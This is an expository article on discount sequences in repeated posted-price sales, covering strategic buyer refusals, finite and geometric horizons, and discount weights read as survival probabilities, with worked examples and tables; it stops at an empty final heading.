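# Discount sequences in repeated bargaining: finite horizons, geometric discounting and uncertainty about how long the game lasts

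## A buyer and a seller who bargain round after round

In repeated bargaining, the same parties strike a series of deals, and earlier deals can influence later ones. For example, a firm and its union settle wages every few years, and a publisher sells advertising space to the same company thousands of times a day. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Game theorists model such dealings as a game with many rounds, in which a player's best move in one round usually depends on how much he cares about later rounds. They represent how much he cares with a discount sequence, which is a list of weights, one for each round. With suitable weights, the same formula covers a game that stops after ten rounds, a game that never stops, and many cases in between. The weights only have meaning within a particular game, so this section describes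 the game first.

Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, call this kind of repeated sale the fishmonger's problem. A seller has a fresh fish every day, and a single buyer enjoys eating one every day. Each morning the seller posts a price, and the buyer takes the fish or leaves it, without haggling. The buyer cannot stock up because fish does not keep.

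The buyer's value, v, is the most he would pay for one day's fish. It is drawn at random before the first day and never changes. The buyer knows v, but the seller knows only its distribution, that is, which values are possible and how likely each one is. In the running example, v is uniform on [0,1], meaning that every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the probability that v is at least p is 1 − p. The same distribution can also describe a large crowd of buyers whom the seller cannot tell apart, a fraction 1 − p of whom would pay p. The fish costs the seller nothing.

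The price in round t is p_t, and a_t is 1 if the buyer accepts and 0 if he refuses. The buyer's surplus in that round is a_t(v − p_t), where v is what the fish is worth to him, and the seller's revenue is a_t·p_t. If a buyer with a value of 0.8 accepts a price of 0.5, he gets a surplus of 0.3 and the seller gets 0.5. If he refuses, both get nothing in that round.

The model goes back to Hart and Tirole's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), which studied long relationships in which trade gradually reveals the buyer's private value. Much of the later interest comes from online advertising. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed explain in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) that advertising exchanges sell space by auction with a minimum price, but a fair share of the auctions attract only one bidder. In those auctions the minimum price is a posted price,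 and the same advertiser may return thousands of times that day.

The problem is hard because the buyer's value stays the same from round to round. Each answer therefore gives the seller evidence about that value, and the buyer knows this. If the value were drawn anew each round from a distribution the seller already knew, earlier answers would not help the seller set the next price.

### One sale or many

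Much of the classic work on bargaining concerns a single good. The seller may post one price after another, but the first acceptance ends the game. *Lecture 8* (Pei, 2023) distinguishes these models from repeated bargaining, in which the players may trade many times.

A buyer who accepts a price for a house has nothing more to fear from the seller, but one who buys a fish at 0.5 has to come back tomorrow to a seller who now has reason to try 0.6. In the single-sale game the seller learns only from refusals, and in the standard equilibria he lowers his price until the buyer accepts. In repeated sales he also learns from acceptances, so prices can rise as well as fall. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, relate this to the ratchet effect in regulation, where a firm that performs well this year gets a harder target next year and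 so has a reason to hold back.

Posted prices also let only one side make proposals. In the alternating-offers protocol of Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1, and the player who receives a proposal either accepts it or refuses and continues bargaining. Rachmilevitch's *Repeated bargaining* (2017) turns this into a repeated game in which the players get a new pie every period, but the next pie vanishes whenever they fail to agree on the current one.

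### Histories, strategies and commitment

A history is the sequence of actions so far. Osborne and Rubinstein, in *Extensive games*, call a history terminal if the game ends there and nonterminal if a player still has to move. In the fish example, "0.5, refused, 0.25, accepted" is a history after two days. Both players see the prices and the answers, but only the buyer knows his own value.

A strategy specifies an action for every history at which the player might have to move. For a seller who never randomises, a pricing rule for two rounds consists of three prices: the first price, the second price after an acceptance and the second price after a refusal. Three rounds require seven prices and ten rounds require 1,023, because the buyer can accept or refuse each offer, which doubles the number of prices needed for the next round.

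In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing his strategy while the other keeps to his. This condition alone still allows empty threats. Suppose that only one day remains and the seller knows the value is 0.8. The buyer plans to refuse any price above 0.1, and the seller charges 0.1. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, but it depends on a threat that the buyer would have no reason to carry out. If the seller charged 0.5, the buyer would gain 0.3 by accepting and nothing by refusing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to be best replies to each other in every subgame, meaning every smaller game that begins partway through the large one, including those that nobody expects to reach.

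Backward induction finds these equilibria by starting from the last day. On that day, a buyer with a known value of 0.8 accepts any price below 0.8, so the seller charges 0.8 or slightly less, whatever happened earlier. The buyer therefore gains nothing by refusing that price the day before, so the seller charges it then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so repetition does not change the price when the seller knows the buyer's value and both players know which day is the last.

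MIT OpenCourseWare's *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibrium* gives two conditions for backward induction. The game must have a finite horizon, because otherwise there is no last day to start from. It must also have perfect information, which means that whoever moves knows everything that has happened so far, including the outcomes of any chance events. The fishmonger's problem fails the second condition because the value is private.

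Reasoning from the last period still helps somewhat there. Pei's lecture applies it to a game with the roles swapped, in which the buyer names the prices and the seller's cost is private. In the last period the buyer has no reason to offer more than the highest cost he still thinks possible, since any seller would accept an offer above that. Sellers can foresee this, so none of them holds out for more one period earlier, and the same limit applies in every period before that. The argument gives an upper limit on the prices but doesn't determine them exactly.

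Commitment completely removes the buyer's side of the difficulty. The seller commits by announcing, before play, a binding rule for how prices will respond to the buyer's answers. Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, observe that the game then has just two stages. The seller picks a rule, and then the buyer, who knows both the rule and his own value, picks his answers. If there is a last day, the buyer can work backwards from it without guessing. A seller who has not committed sets each price as it suits him that day, so an analysis has to include his beliefs about the buyer as well as his actions.

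A fishmonger would have trouble committing to next month's prices, but commitment is more realistic when software sets the prices. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) argue in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that an announced pricing rule matches what advertising exchanges do in practice.

### The best single price

Take one day by itself. A seller who charges p earns p if the buyer's value is at least p and nothing otherwise. His expected revenue is the price times the probability of a sale:

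R(p) = p(1 − p).

A price of 0.3 sells more often than a price of 0.7, but both earn 0.21 on average. The derivative of the expected revenue R is 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 1/2. Since R curves downwards, this is the maximum, so the best single price is 1/2, with an expected revenue of 1/4.

For other distributions, the seller likewise chooses the price p that maximises p times the probability that the buyer's value is at least p. Economists call this the Myerson price, after Roger Myerson, whose work on optimal auctions includes it as a special case. If F(p) is the probability that the value is at most p and f is the density, the best price satisfies p = (1 − F(p))/f(p). In the uniform case this becomes p = 1 − p, so the best price is again 1/2.

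A fish is worth 1/2 to the buyer on average, so a seller who knew each buyer's value could charge exactly that and earn 1/2 on average. At a posted price of 1/2, the seller earns half of that. Buyers with values above 1/2 keep 1/8 as surplus, and the remaining 1/8 is lost because buyers with values below 1/2 don't buy, even though a fish costs nothing to provide.

A seller who can commit may charge 1/2 every round. The buyer's answers then don't affect later prices, so he has no reason to refuse a price below his value. The seller earns 1/4 per round, or 1/2 over two rounds.

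### Why a buyer refuses a price below his value

Charging 1/2 every day looks wasteful, since it ignores what the seller learns on the first day. Suppose the buyer answers honestly. If he refuses 1/2, his value is uniform between 0 and 1/2, and the best price is 1/4. If he accepts, his value is uniform between 1/2 and 1, and the best price is still 1/2. So a natural rule for two days is to start at 1/2, stay there after an acceptance and drop to 1/4 after a refusal.

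The rule works against an honest buyer. A buyer whose value is above 1/2 pays 1/2 twice, and one whose value is between 1/4 and 1/2 pays 1/4 once, for an expected total of 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. Starting at a price of 4/7 raises the expected total slightly, to 4/7 (about 0.571), which Patel and colleagues give as the most a seller can earn from buyers who never think ahead.

Now suppose the buyer thinks ahead and his value is 0.6. If he buys on both days, he gains 0.1 each day, a total of 0.2. If he refuses on the first day and buys on the second at 1/4, he gains 0.35. He does better by pretending that the fish is worth less to him than it is. Mohri and Muñoz Medina call such a refusal a lie, and Patel and colleagues call the behaviour strategic demand reduction. Devanur and colleagues show that a buyer who counts both days equally refuses the first price unless his value is at least 3/4.

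That threshold depends on his counting both days equally. Let w be the weight that he puts on the second day, with the first day counting as 1. Refusing costs him the surplus he could have had today, v − 1/2. In return he pays 1/4 less tomorrow, which is worth w/4 to him now. He therefore accepts the first price only if

v − 1/2 ≥ w/4, that is, if v ≥ 1/2 + w/4.

When w = 0, the buyer is honest because he gives no weight to tomorrow's lower price. When w = 1, the threshold is 3/4, as before. If the seller weights the two days equally, his expected revenue from the rule is (9 − 3w)/16.

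| Buyer's weight on day two | Lowest value that buys on day one | Seller's expected revenue over two days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| 1/3 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The seller could have earned 0.5 by charging 1/2 on both days. Cutting the price after a refusal beats this only if the buyer's weight on the second day is below 1/3. If the buyer is more patient than that, the seller would do better to ignore what he learns from the refusal and keep the price at 1/2.

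He may find it hard to stick to the rule, too. With w = 1, a refusal on the first day only shows that the value is below 3/4, and the best price for that range is 3/8, not 1/4. A seller free to change his mind would charge 3/8, the buyer would foresee it, and both would have to think again. (They do reach an equilibrium, in which the seller earns 0.45.)

Adding rounds gives the buyer more reason to refuse the first price. Suppose the seller first asks 1/2, then charges 1/2 in every later round if the buyer accepts and 1/4 if he refuses. Refusing the first price then saves the buyer 1/4 on every later fish. If W is the sum of his weights on the later rounds, he accepts the first price only if v ≥ 1/2 + W/4. Once W is above 2, even a buyer with a value of 1 refuses, so the seller learns nothing from a refusal. Four equally weighted rounds are enough for this, since W is then 3.

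More sophisticated pricing rules can be just as easy for a buyer to manipulate. Mohri and Muñoz Medina consider a seller who uses binary search to find the buyer's value, always offering the midpoint of the remaining range. A buyer whose value is close to 1 can refuse the first price of 1/2, and every later price will be below 1/2. If he kept accepting, the next prices would be 3/4 and then 7/8.

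To bring the price down, the buyer has to refuse early offers and go without fish he would have liked to eat. Amin and colleagues stress that this is not worthwhile for a buyer who puts little weight on later rounds. Whether the seller can believe the buyer's answers therefore depends on his weights, which we have so far taken as given. A buyer might count tomorrow's fish at half of today's because he would rather eat today, or because he thinks there is an even chance that the seller will have left town by morning. If two buyers can have the same weight for these different reasons, what does a weight measure, and will the two always behave alike?

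## Discount sequences, with finite horizons and geometric discounting as special cases

A weight enters the model in only one place: it multiplies the payoff of its round before the player adds up the rounds. If γ_1, γ_2, ... are the buyer's weights, his discounted surplus is

Σ γ_t a_t(v − p_t).

The seller's discounted revenue, with his own weights in place of the buyer's, is

Σ γ_t a_t p_t.

Both sums run over all rounds t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Nothing in these formulas depends on why a player discounts.

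As in the two-day game, the buyer's answer can depend on his weights. Suppose a fish is worth 0.8 to him and three rounds remain. The price is 0.5 and stays there if he accepts, but if he refuses today it drops to 0.3 for the other two rounds. Accepting throughout gives him a surplus of 0.3 in each round, while refusing today gives him nothing now and 0.5 in each of the other two rounds. With weights 1, 1, 1 he refuses, because refusing gives a total of 1.0 and accepting gives 0.9, but with weights 1, 0.75, 0.5625 he accepts, because accepting gives about 0.69 and refusing about 0.66.

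Vanunts and Drutsa put three conditions on each player's discount sequence. First, no weight may be negative, because a buyer with a negative weight on a round would gain by overpaying in it.

Second, the weights must have a finite sum, the total weight Γ. If every round of an endless game had weight 1, a buyer with a value of 0.6 would collect an infinite surplus whether he paid 0.5 or 0.3 every round, and total surplus would be no basis for choosing between them. With a finite sum, his surplus can never exceed Γv, and Vanunts and Drutsa prove that he has at least one best plan against any pricing rule. Their proof builds the plan one answer at a time, always choosing an answer that keeps the highest possible total surplus within reach. This works because the distant rounds have too little combined weight to make up for a real loss earlier.

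Third, no zero may stand between two positive weights, so the game is over for a player once his weight drops to zero. This keeps the discount ratio γ_{t+1}/γ_t well defined, whereas the sequence 1, 0, 1 would require dividing by zero. After the last positive weight, Vanunts and Drutsa set the ratio to 0.

### Four sequences

The conditions leave a lot of room. They don't even require the weights to fall.

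| Sequence | Weights | Total weight Γ | Discount ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon, T = 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, ... | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0, ... |
| Geometric, γ = 0.75 | 1, 0.75, 0.563, 0.422, 0.316, ... | 4 | 0.75 in every round |
| Geometric, cut off at T = 4 | 1, 0.75, 0.563, 0.422, 0, ... | 2.73 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0, ... |
| Irregular | 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1, 0, ... | 2.4 | 0.5, 1.6, 0.125, 0, ... |

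Γ is T for a fixed horizon of T rounds, 1/(1 − γ) for geometric discounting, and (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) for geometric discounting cut off after T rounds. The irregular sequence gives round 3 more weight than round 2. This might happen if the shop sold more fish on some days than on others and the buyer had to take all of a day's fish or none.

The first two sequences have the same total weight. A seller who charges the best single price of 1/2 in every round expects Γ/4, so he expects 1 in either game.

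Any sequence whose weights never rise is a blend of fixed horizons. Ziliotto (2014), in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, relies on a version of the following identity, in which x_t is the payoff of round t:

Σ γ_t x_t = Σ (γ_T − γ_{T+1})(x_1 + ... + x_T).

The second sum runs over all horizons T. For the geometric sequence above, the blend contains 0.25 of a one-round game, 0.1875 of a two-round game, 0.141 of a three-round game and so on. These amounts add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The irregular sequence has no such blend because it would need −0.3 of a two-round game.

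The identity explains an observation in *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications* (2013), where Goel, Khanna and Null studied a single decision-maker who does not know his discount factor, which may change from one step to the next. A horizon of h steps is then a discount factor of 1 for h steps and 0 afterwards. A strategy that earns at least a given fraction, such as half, of the best possible payoff at every fixed horizon also earns at least that fraction under every such discounting. This is because the best strategy for a blend of horizons cannot beat the strategy designed for a single horizon at that horizon.

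Multiplying all of a player's weights by the same positive number doesn't change his choices, because it multiplies the total from every possible plan by that number. A buyer with weights 2, 1.5, 1.125 therefore behaves exactly like one with weights 1, 0.75, 0.5625. Vanunts and Drutsa set each player's first weight to 1. Ziliotto instead makes the weights add up to 1, so that each round of a ten-round game has weight 1/10 and the total is an average. Revenue figures do change with the scale, so comparing them only makes sense when the scale is the same.

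### The game that remains

After round 1, the players face a new game with the old weights from γ_2 onwards. Dividing these by γ_2 makes the first weight 1 again. The geometric weights 0.75, 0.5625, 0.4219, ... become 1, 0.75, 0.5625, ..., which is the original list. The weights of the four-round game become 1, 1, 1, which are those of a three-round game.

Repeating this at each round gives the total weight of the game that remains, measured in units of the current round:

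| Sequence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon, T = 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Geometric, cut off at T = 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Irregular | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.13 | 1 |

Only geometric weights make the remaining game look the same from every round. If dropping the first weight and rescaling the rest gives back the original sequence, then each weight must be the same multiple of the one before it.

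The four-round horizon and geometric discounting give different results when the seller tests the buyer late. Under the earlier rule, the seller asks 1/2 and then charges 1/4 for ever after a refusal. The buyer accepts only if v ≥ 1/2 + W/4, where W is the weight of all later rounds relative to the round of the test. In round 1, W is 3 under both the four-round horizon and the geometric weights, so nobody accepts. If the seller instead charges 1/2 in the first two rounds whatever the answers, and starts the test in round 3, W has fallen to 1 in the four-round game, and buyers with values of at least 3/4 accept. Under geometric discounting, W is still 3 however long the seller waits, so nobody accepts.

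Only the weights look the same, though. By round 3 the seller may know more about the buyer than he did at the start, so his prices can change over time even with geometric discounting.

### Weights that keep their place and weights that restart

The weights in these formulas are attached to calendar rounds, so γ_3 is the weight of round 3 whether the buyer is planning in round 1 or has already reached round 2. A person might instead restart the sequence every round, giving weight 1 to the current round, γ_2 to the next and γ_3 to the one after that.

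Suppose the list of discount weights is 1, 0.5, 0.4 and the buyer's value is 0.8. If he buys at 0.5 on day two, he gains 0.3, but the price on day three will be 0.8 and he will gain nothing that day. If he refuses on day two, he can buy at 0.3 on day three and gain 0.5. On day one, buying on day two is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to him and waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so he plans to wait. With calendar weights, he makes the same comparison on day two and keeps to his plan. If the list restarts each day, then on day two he gives that day weight 1 and day three weight 0.5. Buying is then worth 0.3 and waiting is worth 0.25, so he abandons his plan and buys on day two.

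*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. The paper lets a decision-maker use a different list of discount weights in every round. It proves that the decision-maker sticks to earlier plans in every possible environment exactly when each later list is a multiple of the first one over the rounds still to come. Weights tied to calendar dates always meet this condition, but a list that restarts each round meets it only if it is geometric, a result the paper credits to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s.

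A fixed last round and a fixed look-ahead are different, although both involve weights of 1 followed by zeros. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a player can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows with waiting: 1/2 in round 1, 2/3 in round 2, 3/4 in round 3 and so on. A player who knows that round 10 is the last waits until then and gets 10/11. A player with geometric weights and γ = 0.9 stops at round 3, where the discounted reward peaks at about 0.61. But a player who always looks just two rounds ahead sees in every round that the next reward is slightly better, so he waits forever and gets nothing.

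Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have this kind of horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think serious problems are rare in these programs, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way. They also show that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in geometric weights, can cause only small losses.

### Berry and Fristedt's bandits

Statisticians used general discount sequences to study bandit problems long before anyone applied them to posted prices. Berry and Fristedt did so in a 1979 paper and in their 1985 book *Bandit Problems*. In a bandit problem, an experimenter repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average payoffs he may not know, such as two treatments in a clinical trial. Each choice brings a payoff and some information. The seller faces a similar conflict between earning and learning, but a buyer, unlike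 a treatment, can change his behavior to influence later choices.

The experimenter maximises the expected value of the weighted sum of his payoffs. The weights may be uniform up to a last stage or geometric, and the geometric case is much easier to solve. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (Yu, 2011) explains that, with geometric discounting and no last stage, the experimenter can compute one number for each arm separately, the Gittins index, and choose the arm with the highest. This shortcut generally fails for other sequences. When two arms have the same expected payoff, the index favours the one that the experimenter knows less about. Berry conjectured in 1972 that this preference is also optimal for uniform weights when each arm either succeeds or fails, and Yu still listed the question as open in 2011.

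Readers who move between the two literatures should watch the word "regular", which has a different meaning in each. Berry and Fristedt's condition concerns tail sums. If b_j is the sum of the weights from stage j onwards, a sequence is regular in their sense when

b_{j+1}² ≥ b_j b_{j+2} for every j.

For positive weights, this is the same as requiring that the total weight of the remaining game, as in the table above, never rises from one round to the next. The fixed horizon and both geometric sequences satisfy it, but the irregular sequence does not, because its remaining weight rises from 2.4 to 2.8.

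The condition matters when one arm has a known payoff and the other does not. Yu reports that under a regular sequence, an experimenter who finds the known arm best at some stage can stay with it permanently. Under the irregular sequence, he may do better by taking the known arm first and experimenting in round 2, when a bad result reduces his total payoff by only half as much as in round 1 and most of the discount weight still lies in later rounds.

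Vanunts and Drutsa call a sequence regular if no two different sets of purchases have the same total weight. This lets them rank the buyer's possible plans without ties, from the smallest discounted quantity of fish to the largest. The four-round horizon fails, since buying only in round 1 and buying only in round 2 both give a quantity of 1. The irregular sequence passes, because its 16 possible totals are all different. So each of these two sequences is regular in one sense but not the other. A three-round geometric sequence fails their test only when γ + γ² = 1 (γ ≈ 0.618).

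The general definition is still used outside pricing. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a paper on learning agents, extends its results from geometric discounting to other sequences with non-negative weights and a finite sum, as long as they decay faster than some geometric sequence.

### Endless play without discounting

The finite-sum condition rules out an endless game in which every round counts equally. Theorists usually evaluate payoffs in such a game by their long-run average, the limit of the average payoff over the first m rounds as m grows.

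No finite loss affects this average. A buyer who goes without fish for a thousand days and then eats well for ever has the same average as one who ate well from the start. If good and bad spells alternate and each is twice as long as the one before, the average to date has no limit and keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, compared two averages of an arbitrary stream of payoffs between 0 and 1. One is the long-run average. The other is a discounted average, which is the discounted value of the payoffs from round k onwards divided by the total weight of those rounds. He proved that, for any weights that never rise, the long-run average equals the limit of the discounted average as k grows, provided both limits exist.

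Whether the discounted value settles down in the long run depends on how the total weight of the remaining game grows relative to the weight of the next round. For example, the payoffs 1, 0, 1, 0, ... have a long-run average of 1/2. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.75, their discounted value never settles, because it is 4/7 before every good round and 3/7 before every bad one. The next round always carries a quarter of the remaining weight. If the weights are instead proportional to 1/(t(t + 1)), the remaining game at round k has k + 1 times the weight of that round, so the player looks further ahead as the game goes on, and the discounted value settles at 1/2. Hutter finds weights of this kind appealing, partly because people aged k seem to plan for about the next k years.

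In general, if the remaining weight grows at least in proportion to k, the discounted value has a limit whenever the long-run average exists. If the remaining weight grows at most in proportion to k, the long-run average exists whenever the discounted value has a limit.

Hutter's theorem is about how a player values the future late in the game, which may be very different from how he values it at the start. If the payoff is 0 for ten rounds and 1 in every later round, both limits are 1. But in round 1, a player with γ = 0.75 values the whole stream at only 0.056. Long-run averages are therefore a poor substitute for discounted totals when early rounds matter, as they do to a seller deciding whether to use those rounds to learn.

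For one class of games, the choice of sequence becomes unimportant in the long run. Ziliotto studies zero-sum stochastic games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the situation changes from stage to stage depending on what the players do. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the weights never rise, and no single stage has much of the total weight, the value of the game is close to the same limit whichever sequence the players use. The weights need some regularity over time. If payoffs alternate between 1 and 0, a sequence with weight only on odd stages and one with weight only on even stages give opposite results, even if each spreads its weight over many stages.

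The fishmonger's problem is not zero-sum, because a sale at 0.5 to a buyer with a value of 0.8 benefits both sides. The seller also doesn't know v, whereas all of Ziliotto's players know the current situation. His theorem therefore gives no reason to think the discount sequence stops mattering when buyer and seller deal with each other for a long time.

### Folding the tail into one last round

In an endless game, the seller has infinitely many prices to choose, which makes it hard to compute a good pricing rule. Vanunts and Drutsa therefore consider rules under which the seller keeps asking the same price from some round τ onward, regardless of the buyer's answers. The buyer then has no reason to change his answer after round τ, so he takes either all of the remaining fish or none.

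Round τ and all later rounds therefore act as a single round with weight γ_τ + γ_{τ+1} + .... With γ = 0.75 and τ = 4, the infinite sequence becomes 1, 0.75, 0.5625, 1.6875. The total weight is still 4, but the last weight is three times the one before it. The seller combines the weights in his own sequence in the same way, which reduces the problem to an ordinary four-round game.

He gives up something by no longer adjusting the price after round τ. Vanunts and Drutsa show that the loss in expected revenue is at most

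(γ_{τ+1} + γ_{τ+2} + ...) × E[v],

where the weights are the seller's and E[v] is the buyer's average value. The bound holds if the seller's discount ratio is at least as high as the buyer's in every round. When their weights are equal, the idea is simple: the buyer can always stop buying after round τ, so he will not pay more for the later fish than they are worth to him.

In the running example E[v] is 1/2, so with γ = 0.75 for the seller the bound is 2 × 0.75^τ.

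| Last round with a new price (τ) | Prices to choose | Most that the seller can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0.633 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.006 |

For comparison, the best single price earns 1 in this game. Each extra round cuts the bound by a quarter but roughly doubles the number of prices. The bound seems pessimistic, though. Vanunts and Drutsa computed the best rules for τ from 2 to 6 and found that revenue settled quickly as τ increased, even when the seller's γ was 0.8, for which the bound at τ = 6 is still about 0.66.

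All of this assumes the seller has committed to his rule. If he hasn't, the players' agreements in the early rounds may depend on what they expect in the tail, even when the tail has very little weight.

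## A discount as the probability that the game reaches a given round

Suppose the fishmonger may leave town for good on any night. Let N be the number of days he stays, and suppose that nothing he or the buyer does affects it. For a given plan, let x_t be the payoff of day t if that day comes. The total payoff is then

x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_N = Σ 1{N ≥ t} x_t,

where 1{N ≥ t} equals 1 if the game lasts at least t rounds and 0 otherwise. The expected value of 1{N ≥ t} is the probability that N is at least t, so the expected total is

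Σ P(N ≥ t) x_t.

This is a discounted sum with weights γ_t = P(N ≥ t). Each round's weight is its survival probability, the probability, judged before play, that the game lasts at least that long. A buyer who counts every fish equally but doesn't know when the fishmonger will leave makes the same choices as one who expects an endless game and discounts it with these weights.

Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, derives the identity differently, by multiplying the total payoff of a game of each length by the probability of that length and then collecting the terms round by round. The payoff x_t appears in every game of t rounds or more, so its coefficient is P(N = t) + P(N = t+1) + ..., which equals P(N ≥ t). In his model, a sender gradually reveals information to a receiver, and the game ends after each stage with a fixed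 probability. He shows that the sender's best plan for an endless discounted game is also best for the game of random length.

The identity also works backwards, from weights to lengths. A game that lasts at least t rounds lasts either exactly t rounds or at least t + 1, so

P(N = t) = γ_t − γ_{t+1}.

Dividing by γ_t gives the ending hazard, which is the probability that the game ends after round t, given that it has reached round t:

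1 − γ_{t+1}/γ_t.

The discount ratio γ_{t+1}/γ_t is therefore the probability that another round follows. For the sequence 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0, these formulas give:

| Round t | Weight γ_t = P(N ≥ t) | P(N = t) | Ending hazard | Expected rounds left, counting this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

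The average length is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.5, which is also the sum of the weights. The two always match because, if every x_t in the identity is 1, the total payoff is the number of rounds, and its expected value is the total weight Γ.

With these weights, whether a buyer gains by refusing a price depends on how long the game lasts. For example, the earlier buyer with a value of 0.8 faces a price that stays at 0.5 if he accepts today but drops permanently to 0.3 if he refuses.

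| Length of the game | Probability | Surplus if he always accepts | Surplus if he refuses on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Both plans are worth 0.75 on average, so he is indifferent. The discounted sums, 0.3 × 2.5 for accepting and 0.5 × 1.5 for refusing, give the same answer with less calculation.

### Hazards and expected length

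If c_k is the probability that another round follows round k, the probability of reaching round t is c_1 × c_2 × ... × c_{t−1}. In *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, Kangas (2026) writes survival weights as products of this form and uses their sum as the expected length of the game.

Geometric discounting is the case in which every c_k is the same number γ. The hazard is then always 1 − γ and the expected length is 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.75 means a 25% chance of ending after every round and four rounds on average. A fixed horizon of four rounds has the same expected length, but its hazards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) models two players who repeatedly split a sum of money, and divides each player's accumulated payoff by the expected length 1/(1 − γ) to get an average per round.

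Survival probabilities can follow many other patterns. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lasts at least five rounds, and ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth round and each later one. The probability of reaching a given round is therefore 1 for the first five rounds, then 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on. These probabilities add up to 9 (5 for the first five rounds and 4 for the rest), which matches the expected length that the paper derives from the ending rule.

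The hazard can also fall over time, as it does with weights proportional to 1/(t(t + 1)), which Hutter found appealing. Scaled to start at 1, these weights are 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10 and so on, and the hazards are 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. A game with these survival probabilities lasts two rounds on average. But a player who has reached round 9 can expect to play ten rounds, counting round 9, because surviving so far is evidence that the game will go on.

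Once the game has reached round k, the probability that it also reaches a later round t is γ_t/γ_k. Dividing by γ_k also turns the old weights into those of the remaining game, so a player who updates his beliefs this way has calendar weights and keeps to his plans. If he restarted the same list of weights each day, he would be assuming that the hazard after today always equals the hazard after day one. For a game with one fixed distribution of lengths, that assumption is correct only if the hazard is constant.

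Requiring the weights to have a finite sum now means requiring the game to have a finite expected length. This is stricter than requiring it to end with probability 1. If the survival probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the game ends with probability 1 because the chance of reaching round t shrinks to zero. But their sum is infinite, so the expected length is infinite, and so is the expected surplus of a buyer who gains 0.3 every day.

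Γ can be a useful measure of length even when the process does not end at random. In *Effective Horizons for Prophet Inequalities with Discounted I.I.D. Rewards*, Kim and Perchet (2026) study a gambler who sees rewards one at a time and may keep only one, with later rewards reduced by known factors. They call the sum of the discount weights the effective horizon, B, and have the gambler accept each reward with probability 1/B. Under endless geometric discounting with γ = 0.75, B is 4, so he accepts a reward only if it falls in the top quarter of that round's distribution.

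### "At least" and "exactly"

In their 2018 paper, Vanunts and Drutsa interpret γ_t as the prior probability that the auctions last "exactly t rounds". The derivation above shows that this should be "at least". Their 2019 paper, *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions with Different Patience*, uses the correct wording, "at least t rounds". The error doesn't affect their theorems, because the proofs use only the weights, but it could mislead a reader converting beliefs about the game's length into weights.

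If the weights 1, 1, 1, 0 are the probabilities that a game lasts at least one, two, three and four rounds, the game certainly lasts three rounds. They can't be the probabilities that it lasts exactly that many rounds, because they add up to 3. Dividing them by 3 gives a game that is equally likely to last one, two or three rounds, but its survival probabilities are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and its expected length is 2 rounds.

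The two readings can lead to different choices. When the game is certain to last three rounds, the buyer with a value of 0.8 refuses the first price of 0.5, as before. If it is equally likely to last one, two or three rounds, he accepts, because accepting is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and refusing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

With geometric weights, though, the slip is harmless. To see why, write h_t for the ending hazard after round t. By definition,

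P(N = t) = h_t × P(N ≥ t).

The "exactly" probabilities are a constant multiple of the "at least" probabilities only if the hazard h_t is the same in every round that the game can reach. If the hazard is always h, each survival probability is 1 − h times the previous one, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1 − h. Conversely, geometric weights have a constant hazard of 1 − γ. The two readings therefore agree up to a constant factor only for geometric weights, apart from the trivial game with a single round.

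With γ = 0.75, for example, the probability that the game lasts exactly t rounds is a quarter of the weight of round t for every t, so both lists lead to the same choices. But if the geometric sequence stops after round 4, the lists are no longer proportional and can lead to different choices, because the hazard jumps from 0.25 to 1 in the last round.

### Paying only for the last round

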